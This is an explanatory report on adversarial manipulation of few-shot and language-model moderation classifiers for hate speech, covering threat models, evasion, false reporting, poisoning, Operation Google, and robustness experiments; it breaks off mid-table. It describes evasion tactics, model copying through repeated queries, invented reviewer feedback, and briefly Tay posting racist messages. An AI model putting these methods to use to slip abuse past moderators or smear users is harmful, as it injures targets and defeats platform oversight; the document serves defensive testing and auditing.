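# Adversarial Manipulation of Few-Shot Classifiers for Hate Speech and Toxicity on Social Platforms

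## How few-shot moderation classifiers work and where they are used

A few-shot classifier is a program that learns to sort texts into categories from only a few labelled examples, typically 16 to a few hundred per category. It needs so few because it starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned the patterns of ordinary language from a very large body of text. Social platforms use these classifiers, and closely related ones, to find hate speech and toxic comments in users' posts. Some users try to make the classifier fail by rewording a hateful post until the classifier misses it, or by submitting false reports and feedback until it flags harmless content. Users who work together can share the methods that worked.

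Automated systems now detect most of the content that platforms remove. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection.

### The path of a post

When a user submits a post, the platform passes the text to a classifier, which returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The platform compares the score with thresholds its staff chose in advance. For example, it might remove anything above 0.9, send anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. If the post "Everyone who supports the away team should stay home tonight" scores 0.7, it goes to a reviewer, who recognises ordinary football rivalry and leaves it up. Many platforms also have a milder sanction, reduced reach, which leaves a post online but shows it to fewer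 people. When a platform removes a post, the author can usually appeal, and a person or a second system reviews the decision.

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for scoring toxicity was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that its scores do not correspond to how common harm is, how severe it is, or how many human raters would agree. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, but when Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, they judged only 2.7% unsafe. So a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that a post breaks the rules, and a platform setting a threshold has to decide whether it would rather flag more acceptable posts or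 miss more harmful ones.

Platforms also split the work between machines and people, often according to how difficult the judgment is. Software from an outside vendor assigns six of Bluesky's nine main labels, covering sexual content, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, which are closest to hate speech. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, staff still make the final decision when a user appeals against the disabling of an account, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

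Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in past appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Anyone who can sway the reviewers could therefore, at least in principle, also sway a model trained on their decisions.

### Two contested labels

Hate speech attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Toxicity is broader and covers rude or unreasonable language, whoever the target is. "You drive like an idiot" may be toxic, but it is not hate speech. The moderation prompt in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) uses three categories: hate speech for attacks on a protected group, offensive speech for insults and profanity that don't target such a group, and normal speech for everything else.

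Hate speech and toxicity are both hard to define consistently. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic posts evidently keep some people reading. Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw's published definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to annotators accepted either one. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, was therefore trained on labels that did not match the published definition. It also scored each text without its context, although a reclaimed slur, or a bigoted remark quoted in order to condemn it, may contain the same words as an attack.

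Disputes over moderating hate speech are mostly about how much to remove. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests language models with two opposed policies. The permissive one removes only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, and allows crude or offensive posts. The strict one removes anything that could seem disrespectful to any person or group, regardless of intent, and removes posts when in doubt. The strict policy would remove a great many real posts that the permissive one would allow. Evaluators therefore need to specify which policy applies before they can call a classifier's answer an error or an attack on it a success.

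### From a sentence to a class

Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, illustrate the method by classifying a restaurant review, "this was probably the best pizza in entire city", as positive or negative. The designer appends "It was [blank]" to the review and has a language model predict the missing word. Models of this type were originally trained to fill gaps in text, so predicting the word requires no new skill.

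The text that the designer wraps around the review is the prompt. Out of the model's whole vocabulary, the designer looks at just two candidates for the gap, "great" and "terrible". These are the label words, or verbalizers: each one stands for a class. The classifier compares their probabilities:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid x)=\frac{p(\text{great}\mid x)}{p(\text{great}\mid x)+p(\text{terrible}\mid x)}$$

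Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.30 and "terrible" 0.02. The designer ignores the other 0.68, which belongs to words like "delicious". Dividing 0.30 by the two words' total of 0.32 gives about 0.94, so the review counts as positive.

The designer can help the model by adding labelled examples, called demonstrations, to the prompt beside the text to be judged. For the pizza review, these might be "I loved the movie! It was great" for the positive class and "The soup arrived cold. It was terrible" for the negative class. LM-BFF, one of the methods Nookala and colleagues tested, picks one demonstration per class that is similar in meaning to the input. At test time, it repeats the prediction with different sets of demonstrations and combines the results.

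For moderation, only the wording changes. The prompt becomes a question, such as whether the text above contains hateful language, and the label words become "Yes" and "No". In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) give the same ratio as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Users write part of the text that the model reads, which exposes the method to manipulation. Because the result depends on the ratio, an edit can flip it by making "No" more likely than "Yes", even if "No" is still unlikely in absolute terms.

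### What changes when the model learns

Engineers can give a pretrained model a new task in several ways. These methods differ in how many labeled examples they need and in whether they change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Method | What changes | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The model's weights, plus a new output layer | Usually thousands |
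| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The model's weights; the output is still a predicted word | As few as 16 per class |
| In-context learning | Only the prompt, which contains the examples | A handful, as many as fit |
| Written policy alone (zero-shot) | Only the prompt, which contains the rules | None |

In full fine-tuning, engineers add a new output layer that produces classes instead of words, and this layer must be trained from scratch. Prompt-based fine-tuning needs no new layer. It wraps each training example in the prompt and adjusts the weights to make the correct label word more probable, so the model keeps predicting words, as it did in its original training. This is why 16 examples per class can be enough for good results on many general language tasks.

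In-context learning does not change the model's weights. A moderator can change the classifier's behaviour by editing a text file, and the change takes effect with the next post. However, the model must process the examples again for every post, which makes classification slower and more expensive. In the Bluesky experiments of Majumdar and colleagues, the best setup with examples in the prompt took more than six times as long as a written policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On commercial models, it took roughly three times as long and cost roughly three times as much.

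### Mistakes, innocent and provoked

When a classifier misses a violating post (a false negative), the abuse stays visible to its targets. Flagging an acceptable post (a false positive) silences someone who did nothing wrong. Moving the threshold for flagging posts reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Majumdar and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full written policy, reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. About 27 in every thousand such posts are unsafe, counting sexual and graphic material as well as abuse. At those rates, the model catches roughly 18 of the 27, misses 9 and wrongly flags about 15 harmless posts. In a million posts, it would miss about 9,000 unsafe posts and wrongly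 flag about 15,000 harmless ones. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts in the sample, but its recall was only 0.12. Precision and recall are often combined into F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22.

None of these errors required anyone to attack the classifier. Some come from natural shifts in language. A classifier trained before people began to say that a pizza "slaps" may mistake the word for a complaint. An adversarial input is a text that somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier errs while people still read the same meaning. For example, somebody might misspell "best" in a review so that the model favours "terrible", although any reader still sees praise. Good performance on one of these problems is poor evidence of good performance on the other. Earlier studies had found that prompt-based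 few-shot models cope well with natural shifts, but when Nookala and colleagues tested the basic method on adversarial inputs, it lost more of its accuracy than full fine-tuning did.

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker touches:

- **Evasion** means altering the text of a violating post so that the classifier accepts it.
- **Smearing** uses false reports or feedback to get harmless content classified as hateful.
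- **Whitewashing** uses false reviewer feedback to turn a correct "hateful" judgment into "normal".
- **Poisoning** corrupts the examples, labels or unlabelled data from which the classifier learns.

An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it after each response from the system. A patient user with a spare account behaves much like this, and a fixed list of test sentences does not reproduce that behavior.

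Two measures of damage recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong label the attacker wanted. The relative drop is the share of ordinary accuracy that disappears on adversarial inputs:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{ordinary accuracy}-\text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}}$$

A classifier whose score falls from 90% to 60% under attack has a relative drop of one third. Relative drop measures how much an ordinary test would have misled whoever approved the system. It does not show which classifier performs best under attack, because a mediocre classifier that barely gets worse also has a small drop.

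### Why platforms wanted fewer labels

When a platform adopts a new rule, a rumour spreads, or a harmless word becomes a code for a group of people, the moderation team has only a handful of example posts. According to Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), collecting and labelling enough examples, which can mean thousands or even millions, usually takes several months. In December 2021 the company announced Few-Shot Learner, a system already in use that could adapt to new kinds of content within weeks and worked in more than 100 languages. Meta attributed the constant change in harmful content to current events and to people looking for new ways around its systems, so evasion was part of the case for few-shot moderation from the start.

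Meta first trained the system on billions of general language examples, then on violating and borderline posts that its staff had labelled over the years, and finally on condensed texts explaining a new policy. The finished system took in a post with any images and links, a description of the policy and, if available, some examples. It could run on the policy description alone, on the description plus fewer than 50 examples, or after fine-tuning on a small labelled set.

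Its main idea was to turn each class label into a sentence. The system would add a statement such as "This is a positive review" to the pizza review and judge whether the statement follows from the text, a relation called entailment. A new category then needs only a new sentence, and the model can apply what it has already learned about the words in that sentence.

Meta reported that the method beat other few-shot techniques by 12% on average and by up to 55%. It tried the system on misleading posts that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination and on veiled threats of violence, which earlier classifiers tended to miss for lack of examples. The company also said the system had helped reduce the prevalence of hate speech, meaning its share of all content views on the platform. It is hard to tell how much the system helped, because *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, Meta's shorter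 notice about it, also credits existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the News Feed.

Outside the large companies, results at that time were much weaker. Wang and Chang tested GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, on three sets of social media posts without giving it any labelled examples. The Yes/No method scored 0.50 to 0.55 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the two classes, while random guessing would have scored 0.50. They also tried the reverse approach, comparing the probability of the post after an instruction to write something toxic with its probability after an instruction to write something non-toxic. With a few unlabelled sample posts added for style, this raised the scores to between 0.57 and 0.60. On one of the three datasets, a plain list of bad words did better than either method, probably because the dataset's creators had used keywords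 to collect the posts.

The wording of the question strongly affected the scores. On one dataset, asking whether a text showed "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" scored 0.55, while a question with a long string of adjectives scored 0.35. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 2022 scores are not a guide to current ones, but the wording is still how a designer tells the model what to look for.

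### Moderation by language model in late 2026

The systems now spreading across the large platforms run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. By May 2025, Meta was using LLMs to take posts out of human review when it was "highly confident" they did not break its rules, which freed reviewers for harder cases, according to a story carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as LLM-based. They cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the company's earlier systems covered around 80 languages, and Meta expects them to keep up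 with regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. Meta promised to switch only where the new systems consistently outperformed its existing methods.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of the story disagree about when LLMs reached the halfway mark. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), puts it in 2026, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for the work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

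In Meta's latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports these results alongside employees' complaints about wrongful removals. The averages don't measure how well the systems handle posts rewritten to evade them.

Perspective API, the best-known older tool, is about to shut down. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone product has fallen. Publishers that still depend on it must find a substitute within weeks, and an LLM with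 a prompt is the obvious candidate, since it needs no training data and almost no setup. This convenience calls for care, because a team can have such a classifier running in an afternoon, long before anyone has tried to fool it.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes Meta and other technology companies as moving toward LLM moderation. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, is preparing guidance for the industry and has asked for advice on how to test and audit these systems.

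Many of these LLM moderators work from a written policy with few examples or none, so they are not strictly few-shot classifiers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual prompt as an instruction, followed by the policy and then the content. From this, the model derives a probability for "violation" and one for "no violation". The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. In their tests on random posts, Gemini 3.5 was almost as accurate with a set of past decisions as examples (F1 of 0.59) as with Bluesky's written policy (0.60).

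Policy-driven moderators nonetheless share the features of few-shot classifiers that matter most to an attacker. Both rely almost entirely on a pretrained model's general knowledge of language, use a prompt to define the task, and decide the class from a few words of output. Both also receive the text they are judging through the same channel as the designer's instructions. Findings about few-shot classifiers are therefore a good guide to what to test in an LLM moderator, but they predict its test results poorly because most of the controlled experiments used far smaller models. The largest model in the main comparison by Nookala and colleagues had 235 million weights.

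## Who attacks a moderation classifier, and by which routes

Before testing a classifier, its builders should write down whom they expect to attack it. This description, which security engineers call a threat model, states what the attackers want, what they can see of the system, which parts they can influence, and how many of them there are. A test result means little without a threat model, since a classifier that holds up against people guessing blindly may fail against people who can read its scores.

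### Two goals

Attackers who want their own violating posts to stay up rely mostly on evasion, or on whitewashing if the classifier uses input from human reviewers. Those who want someone else's acceptable posts taken down rely on smearing. The same people can do both. For example, supporters of one football club might post coded threats against a rival's fans and also report the rival's fan page as hateful.

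Someone whose post is wrongly removed has a reason to appeal. Nobody appeals when an abusive post stays up, so the platform finds out only if a target or bystander reports it. A team that judges its classifier by the number of appeals will therefore notice smearing but overlook evasion.

### What attackers can see

Ordinary users learn only whether their post stayed up, which doesn't reliably show what the classifier decided. A human reviewer may have made the decision, or the platform may have reduced the post's reach without telling them.

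Attackers learn much more from a score than from seeing only whether a post was removed. Suppose a platform removes everything above 0.9, and a small edit lowers a post's score from 0.97 to 0.92. The post is still removed, so an attacker who sees only the outcome concludes that the edit was useless, while one who sees the score knows that it helped and keeps going in the same direction. Perspective API returns scores to the developers who send it text. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech detectors, also gives its simulated attacker a score, along with a label, but no information about how the model works inside.

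Written explanations help attackers further. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful Chinese posts over twelve rounds while another model moderated them. After each round, the rewriting model received the moderator's verdict and reasons. Removal notices usually name a rule and little else, so the success rates in that experiment are for an attacker with more information than real attackers usually get.

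The best-informed attackers have the model itself, which anyone can download if a platform builds its classifier on an open-weight model. They don't know the platform's prompt or examples, but they can write similar ones and test posts on their own copy without the platform noticing. They can also use the weights to calculate which words most affect the classification, instead of finding out by trial and error.

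### Four routes

Anyone with an account can attack a moderation classifier through the text of a post, and platforms can't close this route because the classifier has to read whatever users write. Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 real posts that had slipped past moderation on Chinese shopping, social and local-service platforms, which learned of them from user reports. The writers had used sound-alike words, split characters, inserted symbols and coded expressions.

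Attackers can also target the examples and data the classifier learns from. If staff pick examples from recent posts or reuse old moderation decisions as labels, an attacker can plant a post or manipulate a label without access to the platform's computers. Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that skewing the training data was the most common kind of poisoning in practice. Ten years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. SpamBayes relied on word statistics, so that figure does not carry over to language models. But in a few-shot classifier with 16 examples in each of two classes, a single planted example makes up about 3% of the total.

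User reports and reviewer feedback are a third route. Anyone with an account can file a report, but giving feedback requires a reviewer's position, which an attacker might get as an employee, a contractor or a volunteer moderator, or by stealing a login. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which invented reviewer objections led language models to change correct judgments, both from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful.

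The last route is repeated queries. The attacker submits many texts, records what happens to each and works out what the classifier lets through. With enough results, the attacker can train a copy of the classifier and test texts on it, as Shen and colleagues did, which avoids the platform's posting limits. Queries do no harm by themselves, but they are worth watching for as an early warning because they prepare an attack through one of the other routes, usually the text of a post.

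### What coordination adds

A group can make many attempts at once. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a classifier stops 95% of attempts (*p* = 0.05), one person trying once will probably fail. Twenty people trying once each have a 64% chance that at least one gets through, and 59 attempts raise that chance to 95%. If the builders improve the classifier to stop 99% of attempts, the group needs 299 attempts for the same 95% chance. A hundred people trying three times each would make that many attempts in an evening.

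Real attempts are not independent. If twenty people submit nearly the same rewording, the classifier will probably treat all twenty alike. Twenty attempts that contain only four different ideas behave more like four attempts, and the chance of success drops from 64% to 19%. Some posts may also be impossible to disguise without making them unintelligible to people. But attackers learn from each result what to try next, so *p* rises as they go. In experiments by Jian and colleagues, success climbed quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. The formula is useful for estimating orders of magnitude, but a tester should measure success after repeated attempts instead of calculating it from a single one.

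Groups also share what worked. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a measurement study of the anonymous forum 4chan, describes how users of its politics board, /pol/, organised raids on other sites. A user would post a link to a target with the words "you know what to do", and the thread would fill with screenshots of the target's reactions and details of fake accounts that others could use. Across 19,568 YouTube videos that /pol/ users had linked, hateful comments were most frequent on videos where commenting was synchronised with the forum thread. These videos also tended to share commenters with other videos. A platform can see both the hateful comments and the shared commenters even when it cannot read the forum.

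Once a pattern works, the group can reuse it, and it often works on other moderators too. The 1,001 abusive posts in the *EvoHarmBench* test set fell into three basic types by meaning and style of disguise. Rewrites tuned against one of three commercial models succeeded against it 72% to 77% of the time, and 49% to 55% still succeeded when sent unchanged to another company's model. So a platform may face methods developed against someone else's classifier.

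Attackers need volume most when they target user reports or training data, because a single account has little influence there, and they can now buy that volume. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts and left most of them dormant, probably until they looked established. Meta treats the case as fraud and does not link it to hate speech, but aged accounts would work equally well in a reporting campaign. AI agents could also give one person the reach of a group, though as of August 2026 Meta had not yet seen attackers use them extensively.

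### Operation Google

The best-known campaign against a moderation classifier began before the classifier was widely used. In September 2016 Google's Jigsaw presented Conversation AI, a set of machine learning tools for detecting harassment. On 22 September a thread on /pol/ called for "Operation Google", in which users would replace slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as Google and Skype.

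In *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, Couts found from the forum's own comments that the organisers first aimed to make Google's software censor the company's own name. They wanted everyone to know what the code words meant, so that the software would learn to treat them, including "Google", as slurs. This was a plan to poison the data, and it would have harmed ordinary posts that mentioned Google. Much of the press described the campaign as a way around censorship, which it became when other people used the words in earnest to disguise their abuse.

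Two research teams later measured the campaign and formed very different impressions of its size. According to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, the word "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate on the first day, and "Skype" at almost double. The burst was over by 26 September, and the old slurs were as common as before. The researchers also searched a 1% sample of public tweets for the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in 5 of 3 million tweets, which suggests around 500 across Twitter.

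Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the code words themselves and collected over a million tweets in about a month, with hateful use peaking around 4 October. Most of the gap between this figure and the hashtag count comes from the method. A search for "Skype" also returns ordinary mentions of Skype, while a hashtag count misses people who used the code without a hashtag. The hashtags show that few people openly joined the campaign. It is still unclear how many adopted the code words, and neither team tested whether Google's tool had learned anything from them. Couts expected the plan to fail because the software could already distinguish racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones.

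Magu and colleagues then trained a classifier to make that distinction from 1,999 hand-labelled tweets. In a collection with about equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, it was right 79% of the time, missing 17% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 25% of the harmless ones. If only 10 of every 1,000 tweets with these words were hateful, the same classifier would catch about 8 of them and flag about 245 harmless ones. It used only which words a tweet contained, and a current LLM, which takes the whole sentence into account, should do far better. But the example shows how a campaign can hurt ordinary users without touching the training data, because the platform's reaction to the code also affects people who use the words innocently.

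The campaign's burst on /pol/ lasted four days, while a large labelled dataset takes months to build. A few-shot classifier can respond in time because it needs only a handful of examples, but its builders would be choosing those examples during the campaign, from material its organisers had written.

### Campaigns on record and threats from the laboratory

Evasion by organised groups is well documented. Meta reports that a terrorist organisation active in Syria, Iraq and other countries ran its command channels on other messaging services and sent followers to new Facebook and Instagram accounts. Its members obscured text and images to get past automated detection and human reviewers. Meta removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets, but does not say how often the obscured content evaded detection.

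False reports are equally well documented. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against individual critics of the government. Its members mostly used authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake profiles alone would have missed many of them. Months earlier, according to BusinessWorld, Facebook had removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, that mobilised its members to report posts they disliked.

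A recent case from Bangladesh involved copyright claims instead of hate speech reports. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes attackers who announce their targets publicly and later post screenshots of successful removals. One account demanded the removal of certain posts and threatened the whole page, and false claims against about seven posts followed within two days. None of these sources establishes whether software or staff accepted the false reports, so they show that attackers use this route but not that a classifier failed.

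The nearest public example of poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft promoted it in March 2016 as a program that became smarter the more people talked to it, and it was soon posting racist messages. The company said some responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Fortune, 2016). The case shows the danger of learning from unfiltered user input, but it offers little evidence of how easily users could corrupt a moderation system, because Tay generated text rather than classifying it.

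Attacks that copy a classifier or invent reviewer feedback come from laboratory research. Nookala and colleagues warn that "well-coordinated adversaries" could manipulate prompt-based few-shot classifiers on social platforms, but their evidence also comes from the laboratory. Their experiments used a ready-made collection of adversarial sentences for general language tasks, with no group of attackers and no live platform. There still appears to be no public, measured case of a coordinated group defeating a few-shot moderation classifier in use on a platform. That is weak reassurance, because successful evasion leaves little trace and platforms rarely publish which model let a post through.

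### A threat table to fill in

The table below lists user reports and reviewer feedback separately because attackers need different access to use each. The last column is for the deployer to record, for each row, whether the route is open, what an attacker could see (whether a post stays up, its score, or the model itself), and who checks for the sign of an attack.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Goal | Visible sign | Your system |
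|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the post | Any account that can post | Keep violating posts up | Users report posts that the classifier passed; the same odd spelling or phrase turns up across unrelated accounts | |
| Examples and training data | Posts or past decisions that staff reuse as examples or labels | Either goal | Accuracy on a fixed, trusted test set falls after an update; many new examples come from a few accounts or days | |
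| User reports | Any account that can report | Get other people's posts taken down | Reports on one target arrive in a burst; the same accounts repeatedly report together; more appeals succeed | |
| Reviewer feedback | A reviewer's role or login | Either goal | One reviewer reverses far more decisions than colleagues do, or reverses them mostly for one group | |
| Repeated queries | Many posts or requests, each with a visible result | Learn what passes, then attack by another route | An account posts, deletes and reposts near-identical texts; new accounts send unusually many requests | |

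## Choosing a training method: what the robustness experiments show

Platforms can't stop attackers from rewording posts, but they can choose how to train their classifiers. The main evidence for that choice is a comparison by Nookala and colleagues. They recommend caution with prompt-based few-shot learning in "societal tasks" such as hate speech detection, toxicity detection and author profiling (guessing a writer's traits from their text). They tested none of these three tasks, so how much weight their warning deserves depends on the details of their experiments.

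### Five ways to train one model

All five classifiers in the comparison started from ALBERT-xxlarge, a pretrained model with 235 million weights. Full fine-tuning, the reference point, uses the task's whole labelled dataset. Classic few-shot fine-tuning also adds a new output layer but has only 64 examples per class to train it with, which is not much for a layer whose weights start out random. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) count 2,048 new weights for a two-class task with RoBERTa-large, a model of broadly similar size.

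Gao and colleagues designed LM-BFF to work without the new layer. It fine-tunes the model to fill the blank after the pizza review with the right label word, with one demonstration per class added to the input. The model already has weights for "great" and "terrible", so no weights start from random values. With the same few examples, LM-BFF beat classic fine-tuning by an average of 11 percentage points across 15 tasks.

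*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) starts from a different problem, which is that a designer with so few examples can't tell a good prompt from a bad one. Its method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), therefore uses several prompts and trains a separate copy of the model on each. One copy learns to fill the blank in "It was [blank]" before the review, and another learns to fill the blank in "All in all, it was [blank]" after it. The robustness comparison used four prompts for film reviews and no demonstrations. The program gives a new review to all four copies and combines their answers. If three copies give "good" a probability of 0.8 and a misspelling causes the fourth to give it only 0.1, the average is still 0.63, so the review counts as positive.

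iPET, the iterative version, adds unlabelled texts. Trained models label these texts themselves, and the next round of models trains on the human labels together with the machine labels. Nookala and colleagues ran three rounds with a pool of 500 unlabelled texts and tripled the training set each time. They used two samples of 64 examples per class, and the model trained on one sample produced machine labels for the other. iPET may therefore have benefited from up to twice as many human labels as the other few-shot methods, which makes its results look slightly better than a strictly equal comparison would.

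The names can confuse a team that buys or downloads such a system. In Schick and Schütze's original design, even plain PET uses unlabelled data, and both versions finish by training one ordinary classifier on machine-generated labels. The PET in the robustness comparison skips both steps and keeps all four models running.

### Where the attacked sentences came from

The six tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. SST-2 involves classifying a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, which is the closest of the six tasks to judging the tone of a post. QQP involves determining whether two questions mean the same thing. The other four (two versions of MNLI, plus RTE and QNLI) involve determining how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other or answers it. Full training sets range from about 2,500 examples for RTE to almost 393,000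 for MNLI.

Nookala and colleagues took their attacks from an existing dataset, AdvGLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues built it (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) by applying 14 attack methods to GLUE sentences. Some methods swap in synonyms or typos, some rearrange the sentence, and some add irrelevant material such as a random web address. The dataset also includes trick sentences that people wrote by hand.

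Wang and colleagues filtered the machine-made attacks in two stages. First, an altered sentence had to fool three stand-in classifiers built on the models BERT and RoBERTa, and word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. Then five people labelled each surviving sentence, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on a label and it matched the original. The aim was to keep attacks that fooled the classifiers without changing what readers understood.

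The filters rejected roughly nine in ten attacks. Nookala and colleagues describe the rejected sentences as invalid, but that makes them sound worse than they were. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of all attacks, often because the attacks failed to fool a second model. Filtering still lowered the measured success rates sharply. On film reviews, one synonym-swapping method fooled the stand-in models in 95% of attempts before filtering and 9% afterwards. Anyone who reads a high attack success rate in a vendor's report should ask whether people checked that the altered sentences kept their meaning.

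The machine-made part of AdvGLUE is hard because it contains only attacks that had already fooled other classifiers. BERT averaged 34%, worse than random guessing. The set is useful for comparing classifiers, but a score of 60% on it doesn't mean that 40% of a user's attempts would succeed.

### What the exam showed

The scores below are averages over the six tasks.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop |
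|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Classic few-shot fine-tuning | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF (one prompt, demonstrations) | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| iPET (unlabelled data) | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |
| PET (four prompts) | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |

Under attack, PET's accuracy falls from 78.6% to 57.2%, or 21.4 points, which is a relative drop of 21.4 / 78.6 = 27.2%. The table shows why relative drop is a poor measure for choosing a classifier. Full fine-tuning has a larger relative drop than PET but remains the most accurate of the five under attack. Classic few-shot fine-tuning has the smallest relative drop but the lowest accuracy both with and without an attack.

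One way to correct for this is to subtract the score that guessing would earn. Four of the tasks have two possible answers and the two versions of MNLI have three, so guessing would average about 44%. Classic few-shot fine-tuning beats that by 22 points on ordinary sentences and by 6.5 on attacked ones, so attacks remove 70% of its advantage over guessing. The loss is 69% for full fine-tuning, 81% for LM-BFF, 63% for PET and 62% for iPET. By this measure, LM-BFF is the weakest method, and classic few-shot fine-tuning no longer looks strong.

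The averages also obscure the results on film-review sentiment, the task that matters most for moderation. LM-BFF scored 94.0% in the ordinary test, the best of the few-shot methods and close to the 95.2% of full fine-tuning. On the attacked sentences it scored 54.1%, the worst of all five methods, where random guessing would give 50%. A team choosing among the few-shot methods by ordinary accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was least accurate under attack. Full fine-tuning scored 66.8% on the attacked sentences, iPET 65.9% and PET 61.7%.

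### Checking the claims against the numbers

Some of the conclusions are stronger than the published scores support. Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF was less robust than full fine-tuning on four of the six tasks. By accuracy, LM-BFF had the larger drop on three (film reviews, duplicate questions and RTE), or on two if duplicate questions are scored by F1. The two methods' average drops differ by only 1.6 points.

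The difference between the relative drops for LM-BFF and full fine-tuning is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper reports two results on MNLI-m for LM-BFF with ALBERT-xxlarge and 64 examples per class. Adversarial accuracy is 47.1% in one and 51.6% in the other, so the relative drop is 39% or 33% for what seems to be the same set-up. The full fine-tuning scores under attack exactly match the ALBERT scores that Wang and colleagues had published, so they probably come from there and don't include a measure of variation between runs. The data don't show whether LM-BFF or full fine-tuning loses the larger share of its accuracy.

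Other comparisons are better supported. LM-BFF dropped more than classic few-shot fine-tuning on all six tasks, although the number is given as only five in the paper's text. Its average drop was also nine to ten points larger than those of PET and iPET. iPET dropped less than full fine-tuning on five tasks, but the difference was a point or less on two of them. PET dropped less than full fine-tuning on four tasks, which did not include film reviews.

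Nookala and colleagues also report that more examples and larger models shrink the gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy, consistently on both of the tasks they checked. They varied the number of examples for LM-BFF only. The drops in this table follow from their scores:

| Examples per class | Film reviews: ordinary / attacked | Drop | MNLI-m: ordinary / attacked | Drop |
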